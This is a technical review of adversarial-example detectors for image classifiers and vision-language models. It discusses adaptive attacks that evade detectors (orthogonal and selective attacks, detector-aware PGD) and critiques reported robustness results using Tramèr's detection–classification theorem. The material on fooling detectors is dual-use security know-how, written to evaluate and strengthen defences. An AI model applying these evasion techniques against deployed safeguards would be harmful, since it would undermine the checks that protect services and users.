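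In *Adaptive Spatial Steganography Based on Probability-Controlled Adversarial Examples*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2018) used adversarial attacks to protect hidden messages. They chose which pixels to change with an ordinary steganographic method. They then used the gradient of XuNet, a neural network for steganalysis, to choose whether to raise or lower each pixel's value so that the picture would look like one without a message.

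They tested these pictures on a different kind of detector, an ensemble classifier using maxSRM features, which weight patterns of pixels in the same way as Liu and colleagues' enhanced SRM. Its error rate, the average of its false-positive rate and the share of messages it missed, was around 50%, no better than guessing. The detector and XuNet had trained on the same pictures, which makes transfer easier. Still, this is the closest thing to a test of the parts that Bryniarski and colleagues left out, and the attackers succeeded without differentiating either the features or the vote. But the detector was trained to detect hidden messages, and the same transfer might work less well for perturbations that also have to fool an image classifier.

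Ma and colleagues then retrained the detector on the new pictures, and it detected them more easily than it had detected pictures with ordinary hidden messages. The steganographer had pushed the new pictures as far as possible toward XuNet's "clean" side, which moved them further from real clean pictures. By a measure of distance between groups of images, computed from SPAM features, they were 30% further from clean pictures than ordinary pictures with hidden messages were.

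Ma and colleagues countered this too, by computing the gradient for an output of 50% clean and 50% message rather than a confident "clean". This reduced the distance to 40% of that for ordinary pictures with messages, and a detector retrained on the new pictures made more errors on them than on ordinary ones. In a version for practical use, with XuNet as the retrained detector, the error rate rose from 21% to 27% for one embedding method and from 24% to 32% for another. Tramèr and colleagues later used a similar idea to evade the noise test, by imitating the logits of clean images.

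Retraining the detector once is not enough, because the steganographer can adapt again. In *Exploiting Adversarial Embeddings for Better Steganography*, Bernard, Pevný and colleagues (2019) made this repetition part of the method. In each round, the steganographer chooses the version of a picture made so far that is hardest for the best detector to detect. They proved that the procedure converges. It raised XuNet's error rate from 7% to 20%. It also raised the error rate of a linear classifier with hand-made features from 10% to 23%, although the attack had not targeted that classifier.

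Retrained detectors in these experiments did much better than guessing, but lost a good part of their original accuracy. If the same held for adversarial images, a defender could expect a retrained SRNet to recover some of what it lost to GINA, though probably not its original 93%. A partial recovery might still be too little for a screening service, because a detector with a 20% error rate that errs equally often on clean and adversarial images rejects one clean picture in five.

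## Detectors built to withstand attackers who know them

Steganographers and detectors take turns adapting to each other. A defender can play out the same contest in advance, during training, and deploy only the detector that emerges from it. Mądry and colleagues hardened classifiers in this way. For a detector, the training alternates between two steps. An inner search looks near each clean image for a change that gives a wrong label and that the current detector accepts. An outer update then adjusts the detector so that it rejects what the search found. With a fixed classifier f and a detector g whose weights are φ, the goal is

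minimise over φ: average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ J(f(x + δ), y) + J_det(g(x + δ)) ]

J is the classifier's loss, as in FGSM, and J_det increases as the detector gives x + δ a lower probability of being adversarial. The detector also trains on clean images, because otherwise it could keep J_det low by rejecting every image.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so the defender approximates it with a limited number of gradient steps. The detector learns to reject only the images that this search finds. It may still miss other adversarial images, and a test that repeats the same search will probably miss them too.

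### The first hardened detector

Metzen and colleagues proposed this kind of training in 2017, in the same paper as their activation-based detector. Their attack extends the iterated version of FGSM:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · [(1 − σ) · sign(∇J) + σ · sign(∇J_det)])

σ sets how much each attack step aims to fool the classifier and how much it aims to fool the detector. During training, the researchers drew σ at random from 0 to 1 and attacked about half of the images in each batch, using the detector's current weights. They had worried that the detector and the attack would keep adapting to each other without settling, but training stabilized without careful tuning.

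They tested the result on CIFAR-10 with eleven values of σ and a budget of one brightness step, counting only images that fooled the classifier. At σ = 0.3 and 0.4, the attack reduced an ordinary detector's accuracy nearly to chance and the classifier's to below 30%. The hardened detector's accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ. This is an improvement, but a detector with 70% accuracy would reject three in ten clean images if it erred equally often on clean and adversarial images.

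Metzen and colleagues gave two possible explanations. Hardening may have left fewer images that fool both networks, or it may have made those images harder for gradient descent to find. Only the first would protect against an attacker with a better search method. Their attack can't show which explanation is correct. It combines its two objectives in a weighted sum, so it may use more perturbation than it needs.

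### Training against the orthogonal attack

In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) present RADAR, which uses a stronger attack in the inner search. This is the orthogonal attack that Bryniarski and colleagues designed to avoid wasted perturbation.

The detector is a standard image network, a VGG or a ResNet, that takes an image's pixels and classifies it as clean or adversarial. It first trains on ordinary PGD images with a budget of 16/255. Then, for each batch of clean images, the orthogonal attack takes 100 steps against both the classifier and the current detector, and the detector trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. This takes a lot of computation, so Lapid and colleagues used only 50 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

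Before the second stage, all six detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against PGD on each of three datasets. Against the orthogonal attack, most had an AUC of 0.00, meaning they rated nearly every attacked image as less suspicious than nearly every clean one. The table gives the average share of attacks that fooled both networks, at a 5% false-positive rate and a budget of 16/255.

| Dataset | Orthogonal, before | Orthogonal, after | Selective, before | Selective, after |
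|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 1% | 85% | 2% |
| SVHN | 98% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 98% | 0% | 99% | 0% |

The hardened detectors also worked when the attacker targeted a classifier not used in their training. Most combinations had an AUC of at least 0.99.

Lapid and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, because the classifier never changes. This is true of the classifier alone, but at the threshold used in the table, the full system rejects one clean image in twenty.

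### Signs that the attack failed

These results would be a breakthrough if the attacks were as strong as possible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed several signs that an attack fails because of its own flaws. One is a success rate that doesn't rise with the perturbation budget. Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so a competent attacker can't do worse with the larger budget.

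Attackers did worse against RADAR. Lapid and colleagues report that the attack's success generally fell as the budget grew, which they attribute to better detection of larger changes. At some of the smaller budgets, the orthogonal attack succeeded up to 17% of the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The detectors had trained only at 16/255, so they unsurprisingly missed fainter perturbations, as Gong's detector had. But an attacker with a budget of 16/255 can also make a faint perturbation, so the true success rate at 16/255 must be at least as high as the rate against the same detector at any smaller budget. The near-zero rates reported at 16/255 are therefore too low wherever a smaller budget did better.

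The ImageNet results contain a second sign. An informed attacker can fall back on an attack that ignores the detector, so knowing about the detector should never make the attacker less effective. With ResNet-18, however, plain PGD lowered the combined accuracy of the classifier and detector from 70.2% to 61.1%, while the informed orthogonal attack lowered it only to 68.6%. ResNet-34 showed the same pattern, with 68.2% under PGD and 72.2% under the orthogonal attack. The journal version of *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) attributes ResNet-18's weaker detection of PGD images to its shallower design. Even if that is correct, it doesn't explain why the informed attack did worse than plain PGD.

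Lapid and colleagues also plotted the attacker's loss during the search. It dropped to zero within a few steps before the detector was hardened, but levelled off at values orders of magnitude higher afterwards. They take this plateau as evidence of resilience, but the loss would also level off if undetected images existed and gradient descent failed to find them. The step size may have contributed. In training it was 0.03 on the 0–1 scale, about half of the 16/255 budget. If the tests at a budget of 0.01 used the same step size, each step would have been three times the maximum permitted change.

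The near-zero attack success rates are therefore a lower bound, and probably a loose one, but this doesn't prove that the detectors are weak. They are clearly better than before, and the selective attack, which was not part of the training, also failed. The journal version lists one further limit, that training on L-infinity attacks may not protect against attacks measured in other norms.

### A second classifier that checks the first

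Vashagh and Razavi-Far published a more modest result in November 2026. Their verifier learns to label images rather than to sort them into clean and adversarial. The system rejects an image when the verifier assigns too little probability to the first classifier's label.

The verifier g starts as a copy of the classifier f, which then stays fixed. For a clean image x with true label y, the defender picks a wrong label r and searches within 8/255 of x for an image u that minimises

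J(f(u), r) − J(g(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r)

The first term pushes the classifier toward the wrong label, and the second pushes the verifier away from the true one. G is a camouflage term. For each class, the defender selects up to 256 classifier activations that best separate genuine members of the class from adversarial images aimed at it. G is small when these activations look like those of a genuine member of class r. The search takes seven PGD steps.

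The outer update trains the verifier on the resulting image x̃ by minimising

J(g(x), y) + 1.5 · J(g(x̃), y) + 0.5 · KL(f(x), g(x))

The last term penalizes differences between the verifier's and the classifier's probabilities on the clean image. The middle term is the most important. It trains the verifier to predict the true label of the attacked image, as adversarial training does for a classifier.

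The verifier is therefore a hardened classifier itself and, as is usual for such classifiers, is less accurate on clean images, by almost 8 percentage points on the same CIFAR-10 images compared with the network it checks. Its lower accuracy leads to rejected images rather than wrong labels, but the protection still comes from classifying attacked images correctly. Mathematical proofs make this connection between detection and classification more precise.

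In the main test, the attacker knew both networks and used 80 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. For comparison, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four common detectors using each detector's own score. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results.

| Detector | AUC | Detection rate at 5% false positives | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.791 | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| Highest class probability | 0.027 | 0.5% | 99.4% |
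| Energy (computed from all logits) | 0.019 | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| Distance from typical activations | 0.006 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.030 | 0.0% | 98.0% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the verifier detected 21.5% of the attacks. This detection rate and the bypass rate don't add up to 100%, presumably because the bypass rate uses a separate threshold for each predicted class.

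Almost all of the improvement comes from training on adaptive attacks. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8% without this training. The camouflage term, which gives the method its name, made detection worse. Removing it lowered the bypass rate in the main test from 57.2% to 51.1%, though the verifier was less accurate on clean images.

This attack has fewer warning signs than the tests of RADAR. It nearly always fooled the classifier, and two other L-infinity attacks, neither used in training, had bypass rates within half a point of PGD's. One of the two refines AutoAttack's images with the same detector-aware PGD, so the agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks.

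The test also made the attacker's task harder than necessary by requiring each attack to produce a wrong label chosen in advance. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could try all nine wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and keep whichever passed the verifier, so the share of pictures with at least one undetected attack is probably well above 57%.

With a CW-style attack and an L2 budget of 3.0, the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 95.6%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat this as a weakness against a different type of perturbation, but the budget was also much larger. The old budget allowed an L2 norm of at most 1.74 on CIFAR-10, so the new one permitted every change the old one did and many more. On STL-10, a collection of larger photographs, the L2 attack had a bypass rate of 37.6%, compared with 51.3% for PGD. At that dataset's standard size of 96 by 96 pixels, changing every value by 8/255 gives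 an L2 norm of 5.2, so the limit of 3.0 was tighter by that measure. Much of the difference between the datasets may come from the size of the budget rather than the choice of norm.

RADAR and the verifier rest on the same idea, but at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, informed attackers reportedly succeed 0.2% of the time against RADAR and 57% of the time against the verifier. The verifier's figure is much easier to believe. After years of work on hardening, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison still fails on about a quarter of images at this budget. A detector that almost never failed under the same conditions would be far more robust than any existing classifier, and a test in which attackers do worse with a larger budget is not enough to establish that.

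### Comparing an image with a batch of clean ones

Other recent detectors don't train on adaptive attacks but report that they withstand them. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, protect vision-language models such as CLIP. GeoDetect compares the embedding of an incoming image (the vector that represents it) with those of a random batch of clean images, usually 64 or 128 of them. One version of the score is the average distance to the ten nearest embeddings in the batch. Another is the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an estimate of how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance:

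LID = −1 / (average over the k nearest neighbours of log(rⱼ / r_max))

where rⱼ is the distance to neighbour j and r_max is the largest of these distances.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues support the method with a theorem that adversarial embeddings lie farther from a random clean embedding, on average, than clean ones do. The proof assumes that the attacker pushes the embedding as far as possible from the distribution of clean embeddings. That assumption is reasonable for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the model. But the theorem gives no guarantee against an informed attacker, who has good reason to stay close to the clean images.

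The informed attacker subtracts 0.1 times the detector's score from the attack's main objective. The attacker computes that score with one batch of clean images, and the detector then uses a different batch. The table gives the AUC on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, for attacks that change only the image. The models ALBEF and TCL fuse image and text into one representation, which some of the attacks target.

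| Model and target of the attack | Distance, fixed attack | Distance, informed | LID, fixed attack | LID, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50), image embedding | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.985 | 0.838 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16), image embedding | 1.000 | 0.612 | 0.994 | 0.316 |
| ALBEF, image embedding | 0.998 | 0.514 | 0.950 | 0.718 |
| ALBEF, fused representation | 0.548 | 0.498 | 0.743 | 0.898 |
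| TCL, image embedding | 0.961 | 0.513 | 0.909 | 0.772 |
| TCL, fused representation | 0.329 | 0.506 | 0.847 | 0.918 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues write that GeoDetect "remains robust" in this setting, but their own results contradict this for the distance score, which the informed attack brought close to chance on ALBEF and TCL. On COCO, another photograph collection, the score kept an AUC of about 0.68 to 0.74, still far below its results against fixed attacks.

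LID appears to hold up better, but two of its results are suspicious. On both ALBEF and TCL, LID detected attacks on the fused representation more easily when the attacker knew about the detector. The distance score for TCL also rose. In all three cases, the attacker would have done better to ignore the detector. Part of the increase could come from batch size, because the informed tests on ALBEF and TCL used batches of 32 images instead of 64. The LID version also trains a logistic regression on scores from clean and attacked images. If that training included images from the informed attack, the defender adapted after the attacker did. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also report success against Bryniarski and colleagues' selective attack, but they call AUCs near 0.5 "robust" too, so that claim means little without the detection rates.

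### Judging whole sets of images

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a set of incoming images differs from a reference set of clean ones, rather than testing each image separately. Grosse and colleagues also compared sets of images, using the maximum mean discrepancy, which mainly detects a shift in the average of the classifier's features. USAD instead tests for two changes in how the features vary.

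The first is their spread across the set. If k measures the similarity of two images' features, the spread of a set Y is

V(Y) = average of k(y, y) − average of k(y, y′) over pairs of different images

and the statistic is the squared difference between V(Y) and the spread of the clean set. The second statistic adds random noise to each image several times, records how its features vary together, and compares these patterns between the two sets. USAD combines both into one number, with weights that allow for the correlation between them.

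To set the threshold, the test mixes the two sets, splits them again at random many times and recomputes the number for each split. If the incoming images come from the same source as the reference set, the real split is equivalent to a random one, so the test is guaranteed to raise a false alarm on at most 5% of clean sets, whatever the classifier. The guarantee doesn't cover clean images from a different source, such as a new camera, which can set off the alarm.

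On CIFAR-10, with PGD at 4/255, USAD detected every set of ten adversarial images, while a recent test based on the maximum mean discrepancy detected 29% of the sets. Zhou and colleagues then gave PGD the second objective of reducing the detector's statistic. The table shows the share of fully adversarial sets that each version detected when the attack targeted the statistic in the same row.

| Statistic | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
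|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| USAD (both combined) | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

Larger sets of images help the defender because even a slight difference from clean images becomes detectable with enough examples. Detectors that examine one image at a time lack this advantage.

The attacker could hide the spread from most sets of ten, and the response to noise from more than half, but rarely both at once. The two goals may conflict, or one statistic may have dominated the combined objective so that gradient descent neglected the other. Tramèr and colleagues suspected the latter problem when Yu and colleagues' attack on their own detector failed. Applying selective gradient descent to the two statistics would help show which explanation is right.

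A real attacker can also hide more easily by sending fewer adversarial images at a time. Zhou and colleagues tested sets of 50 that mixed clean images with adversarial ones made by ordinary PGD, which took no account of the detector. USAD detected 90% of the sets when 40% of the images were adversarial, but only 35% when 20% were. The spread statistic alone detected 78% in the second case. In the earlier example of a service that receives 100 adversarial images in a million, a set of 50 would rarely contain more than one of them. The detection rate would then probably be little better than the false-alarm rate, which would still produce up to 1,000 false alarms among the 20,000 sets.

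Zhou and colleagues accept that detecting rare attacks requires much larger sets, and they present USAD as a monitor that works alongside detectors of single images. After an alarm, the service could slow down requests from a suspicious source or run more intensive checks on the set. USAD is best suited to catching an attacker who sends many adversarial images in a short time, for example while searching for one that works. It offers little protection against someone who prepares a single image elsewhere and sends it once.

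## Proofs about detection and robust classification

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier is itself a hardened classifier, so it detects attacks only as well as it classifies attacked images. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proved a similar link for detectors in general. Anyone with a detector that works up to some perturbation budget can, given unlimited computing time, build a classifier that works up to half that budget. Readers can use this short proof to judge a detector's published results before anyone has attacked it.

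### Definitions

In the theorem, the classifier and its detector form one system, f_det, which returns either a label or a rejection (⊥). The system's risk is the share of clean images it fails to label correctly. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a system that rejects everything has a risk of 1.

For an ordinary classifier f_clf, which always answers, the robust risk at distance ε is

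average over (x, y) of max over d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1[ f_clf(x̂) ≠ y ]

Here x is a clean image with true label y, d measures distance, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. One mislabelled point within ε of x is enough to count the whole image as a failure. For a system that may reject, the robust risk with detection is

average over (x, y) of max over d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1[ f_det(x) ≠ y, or f_det(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥ ]

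Subtracting this from 1 gives robust accuracy with detection. The maximum is taken over every perturbation in the budget, so both definitions assume an attacker with perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power.

### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose f_det has risk α, and robust risk with detection β at distance ε. Tramèr builds a classifier that first runs f_det on an image x̂, which may be perturbed. If f_det returns a label, the classifier outputs that label. If f_det rejects x̂, the classifier searches all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f_det accepts, and outputs the label of that point. If there is none, it guesses. This classifier has risk at most α and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2.

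To see why, take a clean image x on which the detector succeeds. It labels x correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels everything within ε. An attacker now moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is right. If it rejects x̂, the search cannot come back empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other point x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

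d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is still in the region where every label the detector gives is correct. The new classifier is therefore right about every x̂ within ε/2 of x, for every x on which the detector succeeds. On clean images it repeats the detector's label whenever there is one, so it makes no additional errors there.

The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes, which protect data sent over noisy lines. The simplest code sends every bit three times, so the valid codewords are 000 for 0 and 111 for 1. If noise flips one or two of the three bits, the result is neither codeword, so the receiver can detect the error. The receiver can correct only a single flip, by choosing the nearer codeword. For example, 001 is corrected to 000, which is one flip away, rather than 111, which is two away. In Tramèr's construction, clean images correspond to the valid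 codewords and the attacker's perturbation to the noise.

### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, a classifier with robust risk β at distance ε/2 can be turned into a system whose robust risk with detection is at most β at distance ε. The system runs the classifier on the incoming image x̂ and searches within ε/2 of x̂ for any point that the classifier labels differently. It rejects x̂ if such a point exists and otherwise returns the label.

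To prove this, suppose the system accepts x̂ with a wrong label, where x̂ is at most ε from a clean image x. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to every point within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x̂ and x. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust at x. Tramèr states the result for any metric, but the proof requires the midpoint to exist. It does for the L2 and L-infinity norms, though not for every metric.

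The reverse construction lowers clean accuracy because it rejects every clean image that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard correctly labels 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of images attacked at 8/255. Turned into a detector for 16/255, it would correctly label at most 73.71% of clean images. It would reject at least 19.97% of all clean images that the original classifier labels correctly.

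### What the theorem leaves open

The search step usually takes too much computation to be practical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a search radius of 4/255 allows each value up to nine whole-number levels, so there are about 10²⁹³¹ candidates. Gradient descent might find an accepted point quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if every fast classifier were easy to fool.

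For the same reason, only some impossibility results carry over from classifiers to detectors. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier would take an infeasible amount of computation, and these results say nothing about detectors, since the classifier that Tramèr builds is slow anyway. Limits that apply to all classifiers, however slow, do carry over. Tsipras and colleagues proved, for certain tasks, that any sufficiently accurate classifier must have a robust risk of at least some β at distance ε. Any equally accurate detector must then have a robust risk of at least β at 2ε. (The published text has ε/2 here, which appears to be a slip.)

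The theorem's practical importance depends on whether robust classification is limited by data or by computation. Tramèr's construction turns a trained detector into a classifier without additional training data, but it needs more computation for each image. If data is the limit, unlimited computation should not help much, so a detector that implies a slow classifier with record robustness is as surprising as a fast classifier with record robustness. Tramèr offers two pieces of evidence that data is the limit. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in a synthetic task with two bell-shaped clouds of points, robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification, regardless of computing power. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also already reaches 100% robust accuracy on its training images, so the difficulty is in generalising to new ones.

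This belief is reasonable but unproven, and Tramèr says the answer is unknown. The current record holder on RobustBench trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, which fits the idea that data is the bottleneck. But training on that many images also takes much more computation, so we can't tell from the record whether the gain came from the data or the computation.

### Checking published detectors against the theorem

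Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. One is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Experts would immediately doubt this result, because the best classifier at the time reached about 79% without external data. The other is a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, which sounds less remarkable because detection is thought to be easier. The two results are equivalent under the theorem, apart from computing time.

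Tramèr then applied this check to 14 published detectors. Few of them reported robust accuracy with detection, so he estimated it from their error rates:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error on clean images)

Adding the three rates can count the same image twice, so this formula tends to understate the defenders' reported results. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the formula's result was still higher than the accuracy of the best known classifier at half the budget.

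The theorem can be applied to a detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021. On CIFAR-10, their classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images. With a threshold that rejected up to 20% of clean images, the detector missed up to 19% of attacks with an L2 budget of 4. At most 5 + 20 + 19 = 44 of every 100 images therefore count as errors, which leaves 56% robust accuracy with detection. The theorem then implies that a slow classifier with 56% robust accuracy at distance 2 exists, whereas the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

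The table gives some of the other results.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L-infinity 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
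| *Feature Squeezing* | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L-infinity 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, L-infinity 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Most of these figures come from fixed attacks, which Tramèr treats as estimates of the worst case. The check is fair to the many papers that called their detector robust, but not to a paper that claimed only to catch FGSM images, since that is not a claim to a breakthrough in classification. Raghuram and colleagues did test adaptive attacks, but those attacks were probably too weak. On MNIST they reported at least 74% robust accuracy with detection at an L2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could reject without also rejecting ordinary 8s.

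Passing the check proves very little. Roth and colleagues' noise test passed easily, with 66% against the classifier's 79%, but Tramèr and colleagues had already evaded it completely in 2020. Not all twelve failures are large, either. Yu and colleagues' figure exceeds the classifier's by only two points.

### The records of 2026

Classifiers have improved since Tramèr's survey, so some of these comparisons may have changed. The current CIFAR-10 record of 73.71% at 8/255 dates from 2024, and the same classifier still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison is for a modified version of that classifier, tested with AutoAttack alone. RobustBench now also lists 73.10% for the modified version, measured with an attack that approximates the gradient of the added layer.

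Two of the detectors imply classifiers that would beat the new record at 8/255 by more than six points. Lee and colleagues' results implied 81% robust accuracy with detection at 20/255, and Li and colleagues' implied 80% at 26/255. The matching classifiers would reach the same accuracies at half those budgets, 10/255 and 13/255. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so both would do at least as well at 8/255.

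The case of Raghuram and colleagues is harder to update, because all the L2 results for CIFAR-10 that Bunzel took from RobustBench use a budget of 0.5 and so give no newer figure for distance 2. The L-infinity results don't show whether any classifier now reaches 56% robust accuracy at L2 distance 2. Such a classifier would have at least 56% at L-infinity distance 8/255, since every change allowed there is also allowed at L2 distance 2, but today's best classifiers already exceed 56% at 8/255. A rise from 10% to 56% at L2 distance 2 would nevertheless be an extraordinary advance. The narrow margins, such as Yu's two points and Feinman's seven, could well have disappeared by now, so the count might be ten or eleven today rather than twelve, but the large discrepancies still need an explanation.

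The check also works on newer detectors. Against RADAR, the orthogonal and selective attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, with 5% false positives. Even if the protected classifier mislabelled 10% of clean images, subtracting all three error rates would leave 83%. RADAR's results would therefore imply a slow classifier with 83% robust accuracy at 8/255, more than nine points above the record. The check does not cast doubt on Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, because subtracting its errors at 8/255 leaves about 30%, far below the robust accuracy that classifiers achieve at 4/255.

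### Certified detectors

Certified defences come with a proof for each image that no perturbation within the budget can succeed. A weak attack cannot inflate their robustness figures, because those figures are calculated without running an attack.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a classifier with 39% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. By the reverse construction, this implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) trained an efficient certified detector that reaches 37% at 8/255. Their detector reaches 32% at 16/255, while the classifier reaches 33% at 8/255. In both comparisons, the detector and classifier results agree to within two percentage points, and they come from different groups using different methods.

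Tramèr takes the agreement as support for his view that rejection roughly doubles the perturbation budget a defense can withstand and does little else. He also concedes that the theorem is less informative here, because computing power helps with certification. Anyone with unlimited time could certify a robust classifier by checking every point around each image, so a slow classifier with record certified accuracy would not be surprising.

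A certified classifier can also serve as a practical detector. The defender tries to certify each incoming image and rejects those that fail. This replaces the impossible search with a fast calculation, but the calculation sometimes fails to certify safe images, so the detector rejects even more clean images than the exact construction would. The 37% figure is also low, since for the other 63% of images the system either misclassifies the clean image or cannot rule out a successful attack.

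### A claim of provable detection

*Provable Adversarial Detection*, by a team at Fujitsu Research, presents what the team calls the first rigorous theory of when detection must succeed. Its detector compares an image's surroundings in two spaces. The first is a neural network's feature space. The detector creates the second by scaling each pixel value to a whole number and rounding it down or up to a neighbouring prime, depending on a secret bit. For example, a value of 0.38 is scaled to 38 and becomes 37 or 41. An attack should move the image toward another class in the first space while changing its surroundings much less in the second.

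The measure of disagreement is the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances inside one group of points with those inside another:

GW² = min over matchings of the average of | d(z, z′) − d(p, p′) |²

where the matching pairs points z and z′ in the first space with p and p′ in the second. The central theorem states that, with high probability,

| GW²(adversarial) − GW²(clean) | ≥ τ, with τ = max{τ₁, τ₂, 0}

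Here τ₁ is the proved minimum for adversarial images minus the proved maximum for clean ones, and τ₂ is the same with the roles exchanged. If the two proved ranges overlap, τ is zero, and the theorem reduces to the fact that an absolute difference is not negative. The accompanying bound on the detector's errors applies only when τ is positive. The theorem therefore makes detection certain only where the ranges are already known to be separate, and does not prove that attacks are detectable in general.

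The assumptions also describe attackers poorly. One limits the average squared shift of the features to dσ²ε², where d is the number of pixel values and σ is a constant, but an attacker has no reason to choose an average perturbation. This is also an upper limit, and a proof of detection needs a lower limit on how far the features move. One of the supporting bounds assumes that the attacked image keeps the same nearest neighbours as the clean image, which is hard to reconcile with the detector's premise that an attack moves the image into the neighbourhood of another class.

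The team acknowledge that the guarantees are local, depend on the assumption about feature shifts, and weaken for smooth changes such as blurring. The theorems cover only the comparison of nearest neighbours, while the working detector also compares the image with cluster centres from the whole training set. On four attacks, detection was about 63% to 76% accurate with the nearest-neighbour features alone, compared with at least 97% for the full detector.

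In the adaptive tests, the detector caught 84% to 90% of attacks by someone who knew its design but not the secret bits. Those bits may add little protection, because an attacker could use the unrounded image as a close approximation. If the scale has 10,000 levels, a setting the paper uses in its calculations, neighbouring primes are at most 36 levels apart, so the secret rounding changes a pixel by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. The proofs do not extend the test results to every perturbation within a given size limit.

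### Cryptographic limits

Tramèr's theorem assumes small perturbations and an attacker without computational limits. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, instead let the attacker send any input, but limit both attacker and defender to running times that grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The trainer publishes a model f, the attacker sends an input, and the defender responds. A defender using detection must flag the input whenever f is wrong about it. A defender using mitigation may compute a new answer, and must either get it right or flag the input.

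For classification, they prove that either defence can be turned into the other. A detector becomes a mitigator by returning f's label along with its own flag. A mitigator becomes a detector by flagging any input on which its label differs from f's, because two different labels cannot both be right. Both conversions are fast, and neither halves a budget. The equivalence is weaker than Tramèr's because a mitigator may still return no label, so it does not turn a detector into a classifier that always returns one.

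The comparison does not hold for generative tasks, where two different outputs can both be correct. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, a later version of Gluch and Goldwasser's paper, includes a classification task whose adversarial inputs nobody can efficiently detect. Each natural input contains a bit and an encrypted copy of it, and the encrypted bit is the true label. A classifier can find the label by reading the unencrypted bit. An attacker replaces that bit with a random one, and detecting the change requires breaking the encryption. Efficient detection is therefore impossible for some tasks, though this one was designed to prove this and has little in common with recognising photographs.

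### Rejecting arbitrary inputs in batches

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a positive result that holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power who may send any input. The defender sees all the test images, without labels, before deciding which to reject. An image seen alone may not reveal an attack, but if an attacker finds one misclassified picture and sends it a thousand times, the repetition reveals it.

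The Rejectron algorithm first trains a two-class classifier h. It then looks for another classifier c of the same kind that agrees with h on the training images but disagrees on many of the test images. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats until it finds no such c. When it stops, h can't be wrong about many of the accepted test images. If it were, the true labelling rule would qualify as c, because it agrees with h on the training images and disagrees on those test images, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training image, so it rarely rejects new clean images from the same source.

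With n training images and n test images, both the error rate on the test set and the rejection rate for clean images are, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

√( (2d/n) · log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. The true rule must belong to this family. Tramèr's theorem does not turn Rejectron into a robust classifier, because his detector gives each image a fixed verdict, whereas Rejectron's verdict on an image depends on the rest of the batch.

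| | Inputs allowed | Attacker's computing power | What the defender sees |
|---|---|---|---|
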